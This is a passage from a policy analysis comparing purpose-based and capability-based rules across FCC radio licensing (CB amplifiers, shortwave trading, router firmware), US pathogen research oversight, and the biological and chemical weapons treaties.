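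The FCC gradually gave in. It cut the licence fee from $20 to $4 in 1975, dropped the ban on hobby use at about the same time, and increased the number of channels from 23 to 40 in 1977. In 1983 it stopped requiring individual licences, but it kept the power limit and still required manufacturers to get CB sets certified. CB had several million users and the FCC had a small enforcement staff, so the agency had a better chance of controlling a few dozen manufacturers than the people who bought their radios.

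CB users also got around the power limit by buying amplifiers that were legally sold to amateurs for the 10-metre band, just above the CB channels. Shops had little reason to ask whether a customer held an amateur licence. In 1978 the FCC banned the manufacture and sale of amplifiers that worked between 24 and 35 MHz, a range that includes both the CB channels and the 10-metre band. Amateurs could still build their own, but they lost access to factory-made 10-metre amplifiers because CB users had misused them.

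The FCC later narrowed the ban. The modern rule denies certification to amplifiers that boost signals between 26 and 28 MHz or that a user could easily modify to do so. *Standards for certification of external RF power amplifiers* (2015), the relevant section of the federal rules, also limited amplification to 15 decibels, or about 32 times the input power. A 4-watt CB set can drive such an amplifier to only about 126 watts, whereas an amateur with a 50-watt transmitter can reach the full 1,500 watts. The limit makes the amplifier much less useful to CB operators without anyone having to check who is buying it.

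Amateur transmitters generally don't need certification, and some sellers put an amateur label on their radios. In 2004 the FCC proposed a $125,000 fine for Pilot Travel Centers, a chain of truck stops, for selling radios that were labelled as 10-metre amateur sets but that customers could easily convert to CB. In 2020 it fined HobbyKing, a retailer of model aircraft and drones, nearly $2.9 million over drone video transmitters that could also operate outside the amateur bands. In both cases the FCC looked at what the equipment could do and gave little weight to the purpose on the label.

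### Shortwave trading on research licences

Trading firms make money by learning a price in one city and acting on it in another before their competitors can. Shortwave radio helps because its signals bend back to earth from the ionosphere, an electrically charged region of the upper atmosphere, so a single transmitter can reach across an ocean. Light travels through glass fibre at only about two-thirds the speed of radio waves through air, so over the roughly 6,400 kilometres from Chicago to London, a signal takes at least 31 milliseconds by fibre and a little over 21 by radio. A shortwave link can carry only a small amount of data, but that is enough to send a price.

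American rules don't allow commercial shortwave data links to other countries, as Experimental Radio News' *High-power shortwave trading* explains. Affiliates of several trading firms took out experimental licences instead. The FCC licensed one of them, Toggle Communications, in November 2015, according to the FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). By April 2023 the affiliates held at least eight such licences, listed in the Shortwave Modernization Coalition's *Petition for Rulemaking* (2023). The coalition's members include Jump Trading, Virtu, DRW, IMC, Optiver and Tower Research.

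The firms did carry out technical work. The Shortwave Modernization Coalition describes systems that listen before transmitting and change frequency when another signal appears. Product development is a legitimate use of an experimental licence, and one affiliate, RCA Telecom, told the FCC that it was working "toward developing a system for commercial use".

Yet after ten years the experiment is hard to tell apart from a regular service. Radio World's *Financial Traders Seek Permanency for Shortwave Data* reports that the coalition told the FCC in December 2025 that its members had benefited "substantially" from these links over the past decade and would lose an efficient way of delivering data without them. Experimental Radio News' *HF trading lobby presses on* quotes the coalition's consultants as saying that the band carries market information "to inform decisions on trades". Skywave Networks,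 a competitor that sells its own shortwave technology, complained that firms were using experimental licences for "production purposes". Skywave has an interest in saying so, but the coalition's account of the benefits also suggests production use.

The licence terms may not prohibit this. Experimental licensees "are not permitted to provide commercial service, charge fees or receive payments", but a firm that sends prices to its own traders can profit from the trades without charging anyone for the radio link. Ball and Ramakrishnan's imagined AI developer, which makes money on the markets with a model it never releases, would be in much the same position. If the firms have been trading on the signals, this looks like avoision, since the ban on commercial service was presumably meant to stop businesses from using research licences for profit.

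Outsiders had few ways to check what a transmitter was being used for. In October 2014 the FCC licensed MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, to test shortwave links between fixed sites in Massachusetts and New York, according to TV Technology's *List of Experimental Licenses Reveals Interesting HF Data Comm Experiments*. If the data were encoded, someone listening with a receiver could hardly tell such tests from a trading link. Trading affiliates also withheld parts of their experimental plans as commercially sensitive. Skywave requested the withheld parts under freedom of information law, but the FCC refused in December 2025, partly because disclosure would help competitors.

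Some of the stations didn't have to give a call sign, because the FCC had granted them waivers that it never explained. One was WK2XJK in Alpine, New Jersey, which had permission to radiate 16 kilowatts in a range that included the amateurs' 20-metre band. In early 2021 most of the coalition's members received a law firm's letter alleging harmful interference. They dismissed it as vague, partly because it named no call sign or location. The coalition's claim that no member had received a verified complaint is weaker evidence than it seems, because a listener would have struggled to supply a call sign for a station with a waiver.

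On December 17, 2025, after other spectrum users complained of interference, the FCC wrote to experimental licensees and withdrew the waivers. A station must now identify itself in plain voice or Morse at least every half hour, with digital encoding switched off, or lose its licence. Amateurs will be able to trace interference more easily, but they won't be able to tell whether the data a station sends between identifications are test patterns or Treasury futures prices.

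In its 2023 petition, the coalition tried to replace this arrangement with an openly commercial one, asking the FCC to let businesses send data over fixed long-distance links between 2 and 25 MHz with up to 20 kilowatts, 20 times the present limit for business stations there. It argued that there is little business use of the band, accounting for only 61 of 21,507 active licences. Its engineering study simulated transmissions from Chicago and New York at different hours, seasons and levels of solar activity. The study concluded that licensees could avoid harmful interference if they had several frequencies and switched between them.

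Amateur radio operators were unconvinced. Nine of the bands adjoin or overlap amateur bands, and ARRL objected that the study had ignored signals that travel along the ground and the lower background noise in rural areas, where weak signals are easier to hear and to disrupt. The US Coast Guard feared a general rise in background noise. The petition drew about 900 comments, many from amateurs who wanted the FCC to reject it. It was still pending in January 2026, and no later FCC decision is known. The firms can keep renewing their experimental licences in the meantime, but the coalition complains that permanent inaction amounts to a refusal.

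In 2025, three companies with ties to trading obtained licences under another label, as international broadcasters. One of them, Turms, had proposed to distribute financial news and data in programmes prepared at clients' request. The FCC granted the licence but specified that it didn't cover "subscription-based data transmissions", as Radio World's *Mystery Surrounds 3 Pending U.S. Shortwave Stations* reports. The FCC thus excluded the doubtful use before the station went on the air, which is much easier than proving afterwards that the station was used that way.

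### The locked routers

Under Part 15, nobody has a reason to lie about purpose, but a device that is weak when it leaves the factory may transmit more strongly after its owner changes the software. Wi-Fi at 5 GHz shares some frequencies with the weather radar that airports use to detect dangerous winds, and the FCC had found wireless equipment interfering with that radar.

In March 2015 the FCC issued security requirements for the software in 5 GHz devices. Makers had to show how they would stop users from changing the radio's power and frequency beyond the approved limits. The FCC also asked how they kept third-party firmware, the basic software that runs a device, from being installed, and gave the popular DD-WRT as an example. Later that year the FCC said it hadn't meant to ban such firmware, but some makers found it simpler to lock the whole router than to isolate the few settings that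 control the radio. EFF, a digital rights group, describes the result as an unintended consequence that shut out open-source developers.

Most of those people replaced firmware to fix security holes, add features or keep an old router working after its maker had stopped updating it, not to transmit illegally. Asus promised to keep supporting them, according to Techdirt's *FCC Demands TP-Link Support Open Source Third-Party Firmware On Its Routers* (2016). TP-Link's software updates, however, blocked outside firmware.

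Some TP-Link routers also had a country setting, and American owners could exceed the approved power on certain 2.4 GHz channels by changing it. CommLawBlog's *Marketing Wi-Fi Gear with Changeable Country Code Draws $200,000 Penalty and More* (2016) explains that makers include such settings to avoid building a separate model for every country's rules. In August 2016 TP-Link agreed to pay $200,000 and remove the setting. The FCC's *Equipment Marketing* page lists a similar settlement with Asus for $240,000.

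The FCC used the case to address the damage from its own 5 GHz requirements. To avoid further penalties, TP-Link had to work with open-source developers and chip makers so that customers could install other firmware, according to Lunarsoft's *FCC forces TP-Link to support open source firmware on routers*, a copy of an Ars Technica report. The company also had to investigate how to protect the radio settings while leaving the rest of the router open. This was sensible, but it bound only one manufacturer, and a duty to investigate is weaker than a duty to unlock routers by a certain date. The problem is harder with downloadable AI models, because a developer may not be able to separate the dangerous settings from the rest.

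### When the purpose rule held

The ban on business use of amateur radio has lasted for generations. Listeners have helped sustain it, but businesses have also had little reason to break it. A taxi company can reach its drivers by mobile phone, which is private and doesn't require an examination. The ban would have been harder to maintain if amateur frequencies had offered businesses something they couldn't buy elsewhere.

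Shortwave trading comes closer to that test. Amateur licences weren't a realistic option for the trading firms because they would have exposed the firms' data, capped their power at 1,500 watts and plainly forbidden the business. Experimental licences allowed more power, encoded data, confidential plans and sometimes anonymity. Both regimes restrict commercial use, but the firms chose the one where it was harder to see. The FCC could make experimental purpose easier to check by requiring licensees to publish results after a few years, or by refusing to renew licences for experiments with no question left to answer.

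Other radio services relied more on power limits. CB survived the end of licensing because most sets still put out only a few watts, and all of Part 15 relies on low power in the same way. An incompetent amateur transmitting at 1,500 watts can disrupt reception over a wide area, which is a good reason to require an examination. But the examination tests competence rather than purpose, and the FCC could require it of commercial operators too.

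The stronger reason for excluding business from the amateur bands is crowding. A chat about the weather causes as much interference as a paid message sent at the same power and frequency, but purpose affects how many people want to transmit and for how many hours a day. A trading firm would send data whenever the markets were open, while most amateurs would transmit for fewer hours.

But hobbyists can also crowd a band. The General Mobile Radio Service, which families and clubs use for local conversations, has only eight pairs of frequencies for its relay stations and more than 300,000 licensees. In February 2026, FCC agents monitored a network in Georgia that had joined nearly two dozen of these stations over the internet, so that one conversation occupied channels across a large area. ARRL's *FCC Cites GMRS Licensee for Illegal Linked Repeater Network* (2026) reports that the FCC issued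 a notice of violation for the links, which would have been legal on the amateur bands, and gave the operator 20 days to explain.

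## Biological research: rules that follow the organism and rules that follow the funding

Radio regulators have to tell genuine experiments from businesses using a research licence, but most people who handle dangerous microbes really are doing research, so a research exemption would cover nearly all of them. American rules therefore depend on which organism a scientist has, what her experiment is likely to produce and who pays for it, and rarely on her motive. Some of the strictest rules apply only to publicly funded work, so a private laboratory may do research that a federal grant can't pay for.

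### Containment follows the organism and the procedure

Biologists sort microbes into four risk groups by how badly the microbes harm people and whether a vaccine or treatment exists. Microbes in group 1 don't make healthy adults ill, and those in group 2 rarely cause serious disease. Those in groups 3 and 4 cause serious or fatal disease, which doctors can sometimes prevent or treat for group 3 but usually can't for group 4.

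Biosafety levels, also numbered 1 to 4, describe the laboratory.

| Biosafety level | Typical organism | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless laboratory strains of *E. coli* | Open bench, hand washing, no food |
| 2 | *Salmonella* | Limited access, and enclosed cabinets for work that could create a spray |
| 3 | The tuberculosis bacterium | Enclosed cabinets for all work with the organism, two sets of doors and air that flows inward |
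| 4 | Ebola virus | Sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply, in an isolated area |

The biosafety level often matches the organism's risk group, but the procedure can change it. The anthrax bacterium is in risk group 2 in the United States. A hospital laboratory may test a patient's sample for it at level 2, but a laboratory that grows it in large quantities, or does work likely to put it into the air, should use level 3.

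The requirements in this scheme don't depend on why someone is growing the bacteria. A vaccine company, a university group and an amateur following the same procedure with the same culture would need the same cabinet and airflow. The scheme is capability-based, and it works because biologists know from experience what most of these organisms can do.

That experience is less useful once someone alters the organism. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, asked in its *Request for Comment* (2026) whether risk groups should remain the starting point for assessing genetically modified agents.

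### Funding, possession and purpose

No single American law requires every laboratory to follow the biosafety levels. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) describes a mixture of federal law, federal guidance and self-governance. A laboratory's duties depend on which of these apply to it.

The NIH Guidelines, which date from 1976, cover research with altered or synthetic genetic material. If NIH supports any such research at an institution, the institution must follow the Guidelines in all its research of this kind, including projects that a company or charity funds. A committee at the institution reviews the experiments, and an institution that breaks the rules can lose its NIH funding. A biotechnology company with no NIH money may follow the Guidelines voluntarily.

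The funding trigger is easy to check, because NIH knows whom it funds. But funding is a poor indicator of danger, and so is genetic alteration. The NIH Guidelines do not cover a laboratory that studies unaltered tuberculosis bacteria, even if NIH funds it.

In August 2026 NIH proposed a replacement that would also cover natural microbes that cause human disease. The draft was still under consideration in mid-November, according to Harvard Medical School. It would let a single committee member approve some low-risk work, such as research with well-characterised cell lines (NIH, 2026). Institutions would have to post all their incident reports on a public website. Like the current rules, the draft would not bind institutions that take no NIH money.

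The Select Agent rules, by contrast, apply to anyone who possesses a listed microbe or toxin. They exist partly because a man lied about his purpose. Morse (2015), who co-chaired the government committee that designed the first version, recounts the case in *Pathogen Security*.

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a commercial supplier. The supplier told him he needed to run an established laboratory to open an account, so he faxed false information on a fake letterhead. When he phoned to complain about the delay, his description of the planned experiments made the staff suspicious. Police found the unopened vials in his car's glove compartment. No law had forbidden him to have them, and he pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

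The supplier had in effect applied its own purpose-based rule, and a fax was enough to satisfy it.

A law passed the next year required laboratories to register before they shipped or received listed agents, but let them keep old stocks without telling anyone. When someone mailed anthrax spores in 2001, killing five people, the FBI asked for a list of laboratories that held the bacterium and got one that was probably incomplete. In 2002 Congress extended registration to possession and use, and the government began to check the background of everyone who needed access. By the end of 2012, Morse writes, more than 400 facilities and 13,000 individuals were registered.

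Purpose does matter in one part of the law. Since 2001 it has been a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to possess a biological agent without a "prophylactic, protective, bona fide research, or other peaceful purpose" that reasonably justifies its type and quantity. The wording echoes the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. Prosecutors could use this offence against someone like Harris. But a legitimate purpose isn't enough on its own, because a researcher with a listed microbe must still register.

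The exemptions mostly depend on how dangerous the material is. The rules exclude some less harmful strains and small amounts of certain toxins. A hospital laboratory that finds a listed microbe in a patient's sample needn't register if it reports the finding and then destroys the sample or sends it to a registered laboratory, normally within seven days. This exemption does depend on why the laboratory has the microbe, but the time limit prevents the hospital from building up a collection.

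A list can control only known supplies of the microbes on it. Many of these microbes live in soil or animals, and Morse notes that scientists have debated whether the rules would stop a trained microbiologist from isolating one.

### From ferrets to a funding ban

The people who write a list also can't predict what a scientist will make. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin separately produced versions of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. NIH had funded both. The researchers wanted to learn whether the virus could start a pandemic and which changes health agencies should look for. Critics feared that the altered virus might escape or that someone might use the papers to make it again.

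In December 2011 a federal advisory board recommended leaving key details out of the papers. It changed its mind in March 2012 after seeing revised versions, and journals published both that year. Few people doubted that the purpose was scientific. The dispute was about whether anyone should make such a virus, even for a good reason, so a rule based on purpose would not have helped settle it.

The US government responded with policies based on the foreseeable result of an experiment. In 2012 it began reviewing "dual-use research of concern", meaning research that others could directly misuse, but only for 15 listed agents and seven kinds of experiment. A 2014 policy required universities to review such work themselves. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the government paused funding for gain-of-function research, defined as experiments likely to make influenza, SARS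 or MERS viruses more dangerous. Case-by-case review replaced the pause in December 2017.

A policy of May 2024 combined these strands. COGR, an association of research institutions whose members would have to do the paperwork, complained that it "vastly expands" the number of agents and experiments needing review. Universities spent a year preparing for it to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), directing officials to revise or replace the policy and, in the meantime, to arrange the suspension of federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research."

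The replacement was due within 120 days but took more than a year. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, bans all federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. To fall under the ban, an experiment must seek, achieve or run a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, which include making an agent spread more easily, helping it to defeat a vaccine and re-creating an extinct one. It must also be capable of serious harm to society, such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes this as a move from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of research.

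The word "seek" gives purpose a small role, but it can only count against the researcher. A scientist who tries to make a virus more contagious falls under the ban even if she fails. A scientist who only wants to improve a vaccine also falls under it if her experiment carries a substantial risk of making the virus more contagious. However, a footnote calls for weighing a project's contribution to medical countermeasures against the possible harm, and the policy doesn't prohibit developing essential medical products.

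A separate category, potential gain-of-function research, can still get federal money after review by an independent board, which should normally decide within 90 days. The boundary depends on likelihood and is loosely worded. Work with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome falls under the ban, while work that "could potentially" produce one goes to the board. The policy's long list of definitions doesn't include "substantial risk."

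The scientist applying for the grant is the first to judge whether her project raises concern. She attests to her judgment in writing, and an official at her institution certifies it. Her prediction can be as self-serving as a statement of purpose, but other biologists can at least examine the experimental plan and disagree. The board may also audit up to a quarter of the statements claiming that a project raises no concern.

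If an experiment changes unexpectedly and may now fall under the ban, the scientist must stop at once and tell the funder within 24 hours. This rule deals with changing circumstances more clearly than the FAA does for a hobbyist whose film starts to earn money. But a scientist who fails to recognise the change can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years, so a cautious one might avoid the whole subject.

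Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long advocated stricter oversight, thinks the policy could turn out either too lax or too strict in practice, according to Huxiu's Chinese-language report *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The American Society for Microbiology objected that the banned categories were broad enough to hinder the response to future outbreaks. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

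Much depends on guidance that agencies were supposed to issue by November 17, 2026. On November 16, Harvard Medical School was still telling its researchers to watch for it.

### The same experiment with different funders

Suppose a team wants to alter the genes of a highly dangerous bird flu virus so that it spreads more easily between mammals. The virus is on the Select Agent list. The team could work at a university that receives NIH money, with the project funded by either a federal grant or a private donation, or at a company that receives no federal money.

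| | University, federal grant | University, private donation | Company, no federal money |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH Guidelines | Apply | Apply | Voluntary |
| Select Agent rules | Apply | Apply | Apply |
| 2026 gain-of-function policy | Funding banned | No ban, but the university must report the work each year | Voluntary, though ignoring it may affect later federal funding |

The virus would be equally contagious in all three cases. The government acknowledges the gap in a footnote, saying that stopping all such research in the United States would require further legislation. Trump's order had called for a strategy on research without federal funding, and a proposal for any missing legal powers, within 180 days, a period that ended in November 2025. In July 2026, the new policy still left the question for a working group to explore.

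Even the source of the money can be hard to identify. In 2022 researchers at Boston University combined the spike protein of the Omicron variant with an early strain of the COVID-19 virus. The hybrid killed eight of ten infected mice, a smaller share than the early strain killed. NIH officials asked why nobody had told them about the experiment beforehand. The university answered that it had paid for the experiment itself and that NIH grants had only helped to develop the tools. The university's biosafety committee and the city's health agency had approved the work. But a university pays for staff, freezers and methods from many sources, and can truthfully describe one experiment as privately funded.

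In 2018, Canadian scientists reported that they had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox that had apparently died out in nature, from mail-order DNA that cost roughly $100,000. A drug company developing a smallpox vaccine funded the work. An American company could pay for similar work today without breaching the 2026 policy, although re-creating an extinct agent is one of the seven listed outcomes.

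The policy's ban also does not cover purely computational research unless it involves a foreign country or organisation of concern. A federally funded group may use software to design a new form of virus, and the policy applies only if a proposal includes plans to create it. The White House science office is to convene a group to monitor work that combines biology and AI.

Some American cities have closed part of the gap themselves. In 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, adopted an ordinance that applied the NIH Guidelines to every laboratory doing recombinant DNA work in the city, whoever paid for it. Many biotechnology companies later settled there, so the rule can't have been much of a deterrent.

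### Community laboratories and home kits

Since about 2010, hobbyists have been able to do genetic engineering in community laboratories such as Genspace in New York. Members share equipment, take safety training and generally stick to organisms suitable for biosafety level 1. These laboratories usually have no NIH grants, so the Guidelines don't bind them, though many follow similar rules by choice. The Select Agent rules still apply to them, as they do to everyone.

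People can also edit genes at home. The ODIN, an American company, sells kits for editing harmless *E. coli* with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. In 2017 the Bavarian authorities tested some of these kits and found bacteria that could cause disease, including strains resistant to several antibiotics. Neither the seller nor the customers meant to work with such bacteria. An exemption for hobbyists would not have changed the risk, which came from an organism that wasn't supposed to be in the kit.

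German law required genetic engineering to take place in a supervised facility. In early 2017 the federal consumer protection office reminded hobbyists that using a genetic engineering kit to modify organisms at home could lead to a fine of up to €50,000. Americans who bought the same kit generally did not have to notify anyone.

American regulators have paid more attention to kits for use on people. In November 2017, after the founder of The ODIN publicly injected himself with DNA meant to alter his muscles, the Food and Drug Administration warned that selling gene therapy kits for self-administration was illegal. California has since required sellers of gene-editing kits to warn buyers not to use them on themselves. These rules depend on the product's intended purpose, so they don't control what a customer does with a kit for editing bacteria.

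Suppliers of synthetic DNA offer another point of control. They can compare each order with the genes of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Harvard Medical School reports that, under guidance NIH issued in November 2026, federally funded laboratories have until July 13, 2027, to start buying their synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow the national screening policy. The deadline for small machines that make DNA in the laboratory is October 11. The FCC used a similar approach when it regulated the makers of CB sets instead of millions of drivers. A supplier that screens all its customers will also examine a hobbyist's order. But the duty to choose such a supplier again depends on federal funding, so a hobbyist can look for one that doesn't screen.

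### Britain regulates contained use whoever pays

In Great Britain, anyone who makes or uses genetically modified microbes in a laboratory must assess the risk and assign the work to one of four classes. Before using the premises for the first time, they must notify the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator. Work in the two riskiest classes also needs the regulator's consent. These rules apply whether or not the work is funded by a grant. British law extends the meaning of "work" to include any activity involving genetic modification, so the regulator also has authority over hobbyists working at home.

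Rules that follow the organism avoid the kind of dispute Boston University had with NIH, because the regulator doesn't need to trace the money. They are a heavier burden on amateurs, though. Someone who wants to make harmless bacteria glow has to write a risk assessment, notify the regulator and pay a fee, whereas an American can usually start without doing any of this. But the requirements grow with the risk class of the work, so most of the burden falls on laboratories that handle more dangerous organisms.

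Laboratories can be held to the same rules and still be poorly maintained. In August 2007 foot-and-mouth disease infected cattle near Pirbright, in southern England. The virus had come from a site that housed both a public research institute and Merial, a commercial vaccine maker. Both used the same strain, and their waste ran through shared drains, which were old and leaked. Investigators couldn't establish for certain which laboratory had released the virus.

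This is a clear case of purpose failing to predict harm, because the research and commercial operations used the same virus and the same pipe. Scale did matter, since Merial grew the virus in far larger volumes. Commercial operations may often be larger, but an inspector can measure volume directly instead of inferring it from motive.

### What the rules have cost researchers

The best-known measurement concerns the Select Agent laws of 2001 and 2002. In a 2010 study, M. Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and two colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, counted scientific papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws and compared the counts with American research funding. According to CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010), the study found that research had become more expensive but had not been stifled. The total number of papers rose, and new scientists kept entering the field.

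Morse gives the number of papers per million dollars, including a comparison organism that the team used as a control.

| | Before the laws | After the laws | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| Comparison organism | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

If the comparison organism shows what would have happened anyway, the extra increase in research costs was about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola. Discover's *Study Patriot Act Made Anthrax Research 5 6x More Expensive* reported that the comparison organism's figure had stayed the same, in which case the comparison would account for none of the increase. Anthrax research became much more expensive either way, but the size of the effect on Ebola research is less certain.

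Morse cautions that regulation alone can't explain these figures. After the anthrax letters, NIH's annual spending on biodefence rose from tens of millions of dollars to well over a billion. Much of that money paid for buildings, equipment and people new to the subject, and a new laboratory may need years to produce its first paper. A sudden rise in funding can therefore reduce the number of papers per dollar even if no rule changes. The comparison organism corrects for this only if its funding rose just as sharply.

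Laboratories abroad may not offer a better comparison, because many countries tightened their rules at about the same time. *Bacillus anthracis, “la maladie du charbon”, Toxins, and Institut Pasteur* lists France, Canada and Singapore among the countries with highly stringent regulations. Papers are also an imperfect measure of output. A laboratory that spends more on locks and background checks may publish less but also make theft less likely, and the study had no way to count prevented thefts.

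For gain-of-function research, the evidence so far consists mainly of projects that NIH stopped. Elliott (2025) reports that on June 18, 2025, NIH ordered institutions to review their research and report dangerous gain-of-function projects by June 30. Institutions had 12 days to apply a definition that was six weeks old. The University of Maine told its researchers that the order also covered unfunded collaborations.

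Huxiu reports that 40 projects were paused in 2025 and that about half concerned tuberculosis. Some scientists found this odd, because tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. Other paused projects studied antibodies and had no direct connection with a pathogen. In July 2026, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirmed that the flagged work would stay paused until the agency had its own requirements.

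The count of 40 interrupted projects doesn't measure how much science the country lost or how much risk it avoided. A later fall in publications would also be hard to attribute to the rule. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research* reports that NIH ended more than 2,500 grants, worth at least $3.2 billion, between March and June 2025, though judges ordered some of these cuts reversed. A virologist who left the field that year might have feared the new definition, lost an unrelated grant, or both. Researchers could compare tuberculosis groups whose projects NIH paused with similar groups whose work continued, but this would miss scientists who never applied because of the definition.

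## Weapons treaties and chemical law: permitted purposes with and without quantity limits

The treaties against biological and chemical weapons depend on purpose, whereas American rules on dangerous microbes give a scientist's motive only a small role. Both treaties use the general purpose criterion, under which a germ or toxic chemical is lawful or unlawful depending on what its holder intends to do with it. This lets a vaccine maker grow anthrax bacteria to test its product but forbids an army to grow the same strain for a bomb. The treaties word the test similarly, but only the chemical treaty has inspectors and numerical limits.

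### The general purpose criterion

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975. Article I, quoted on the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA) page *Biological Weapons Convention*, bans germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventive, protective or other peaceful purposes. The article separately bans weapons and delivery equipment designed to use those germs and toxins for hostile purposes.

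The Chemical Weapons Convention followed in 1997, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries it out. Article II defines toxic chemicals and their ingredients as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that don't rely on poisoning people; and law enforcement.

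Article II then allows the exception only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". A government that kept 50 tonnes of the nerve agent sarin "for research" would fail this condition, even if nobody could prove what it planned to do.

The definition of a toxic chemical covers anything that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Chlorine meets this definition. OPCW investigators concluded in 2023 that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped cylinders of chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. A treaty that only listed forbidden substances could hardly have included chlorine, because waterworks use it to disinfect drinking water.

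The Chemical Weapons Convention's purpose criterion covers substances that its drafters had never heard of. The nerve agent that nearly killed the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018 wasn't on the treaty's lists. States later added that family of agents, in a change that took effect on 7 June 2020, according to the OPCW. But the agent was already a chemical weapon in 2018 because the people who used it had no permitted purpose. The American list of dangerous microbes, by contrast, doesn't cover a new organism until someone adds it.

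But a broad purpose can leave room for abuse. The treaty allows police to use tear gas against rioters but bans its use as a method of warfare. In 2002 Russian forces pumped a fentanyl-like drug into a Moscow theatre where militants were holding hundreds of hostages, and more than 120 hostages died. Russia could describe this as law enforcement. The treaty's members did not vote until 2021 that spraying such drugs is inconsistent with law enforcement.

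### A weapons programme behind a civilian name

The biological treaty has no inspectors. Its members promise under Article V to consult one another about problems, and Article VI lets them ask the UN Security Council to investigate. The Soviet Union, as a permanent member of the council, could veto an investigation of itself.

Soon after signing the treaty in 1972, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for microbiology and pharmaceuticals. Its institutes did some work on vaccines and medicines, but they also developed anthrax, plague and other diseases as weapons, with military funding and direction. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, who moved to the United States in 1992, estimated that Biopreparat had employed more than 30,000 people. He had run its plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan before becoming deputy head, and said it could make about 300 tonnes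 of anthrax agent in less than a year.

Biopreparat clearly broke Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, because no vaccine programme needs 300 tonnes of anthrax. But no outsider had the right to enter the plant. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was mainly from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in 1989.

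Governments can also disagree about purpose when none is obviously lying. In 2001 The New York Times reported that the CIA had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet and tested it with harmless material to learn how well it would work. American officials considered this defensive research, but some arms control experts thought it broke the ban on delivery equipment. Studying a weapon requires many of the same steps as developing one, and other countries had no agreed way to examine the project.

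Later in the 1990s, governments negotiated a system of declarations and visits for the biological treaty, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that the system wouldn't catch cheats and would expose defence and trade secrets. The treaty now has 189 members, according to UNODA. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) explains that members were still discussing compliance and verification in August 2026, when their working group had five days of negotiation left to finish its report for a 2027 conference.

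Part of the American objection was reasonable. Bacteria multiply, so a laboratory can grow a large stock from one frozen vial at any time, and an inspector who finds only the vial learns little. The size of the fermentation tanks is more informative, but vaccine and enzyme makers also need large tanks. Even so, inspectors at Stepnogorsk would have found a plant far too large for any plausible peaceful use of anthrax.

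### Grams, kilograms and a tonne

The chemical treaty sorts the chemicals it monitors into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals that have little peaceful use and either have a history as weapons or closely resemble chemicals that do. Schedules 2 and 3 contain chemicals with more commercial uses. The schedules determine what governments must declare and what inspectors visit. They don't limit the general purpose criterion, which also covers unscheduled chemicals.

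The treaty restricts Schedule 1 chemicals by both purpose and quantity. It permits only research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective purposes, and the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* lists the maximum quantity for each kind of facility.

Nitrogen mustard is a blister agent on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but one form of it was also among the first cancer drugs. In one country, a university might study how it damages tumour cells, a company might make it as a medicine, and a defence laboratory might test protective suits against it, all for permitted purposes.

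| Where | Purpose | Most it may make in a year | International declarations and inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| University laboratory | Research, medical or pharmaceutical | Less than 100 grams | None |
| Approved medical or research facility | Research, medical or pharmaceutical | 10 kilograms | Yes |
| One approved defence facility | Protective | 10 kilograms | Yes |
| One "small-scale facility" for the country | Any of the four purposes | Whatever fits within the national limit | Yes |
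| The whole country | Any of the four purposes | 1 tonne, including imports and withdrawals from old weapons stocks | Yes, apart from small laboratories' production |

The limits apply to the combined total of all Schedule 1 chemicals, so a laboratory that makes 90 grams of nitrogen mustard and 90 grams of sarin in the same year doesn't stay in the first row. A country also may not hold more than 1 tonne at any time, so it can't build up a larger stock over several years.

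Purpose still matters below 100 grams. A university may make 20 grams to study tumours without any international declaration. If it wants the same 20 grams to test a gas mask, the purpose is protective, and production must take place at one of the two facilities allowed to do such work, presumably because defence research is closest to weapons research.

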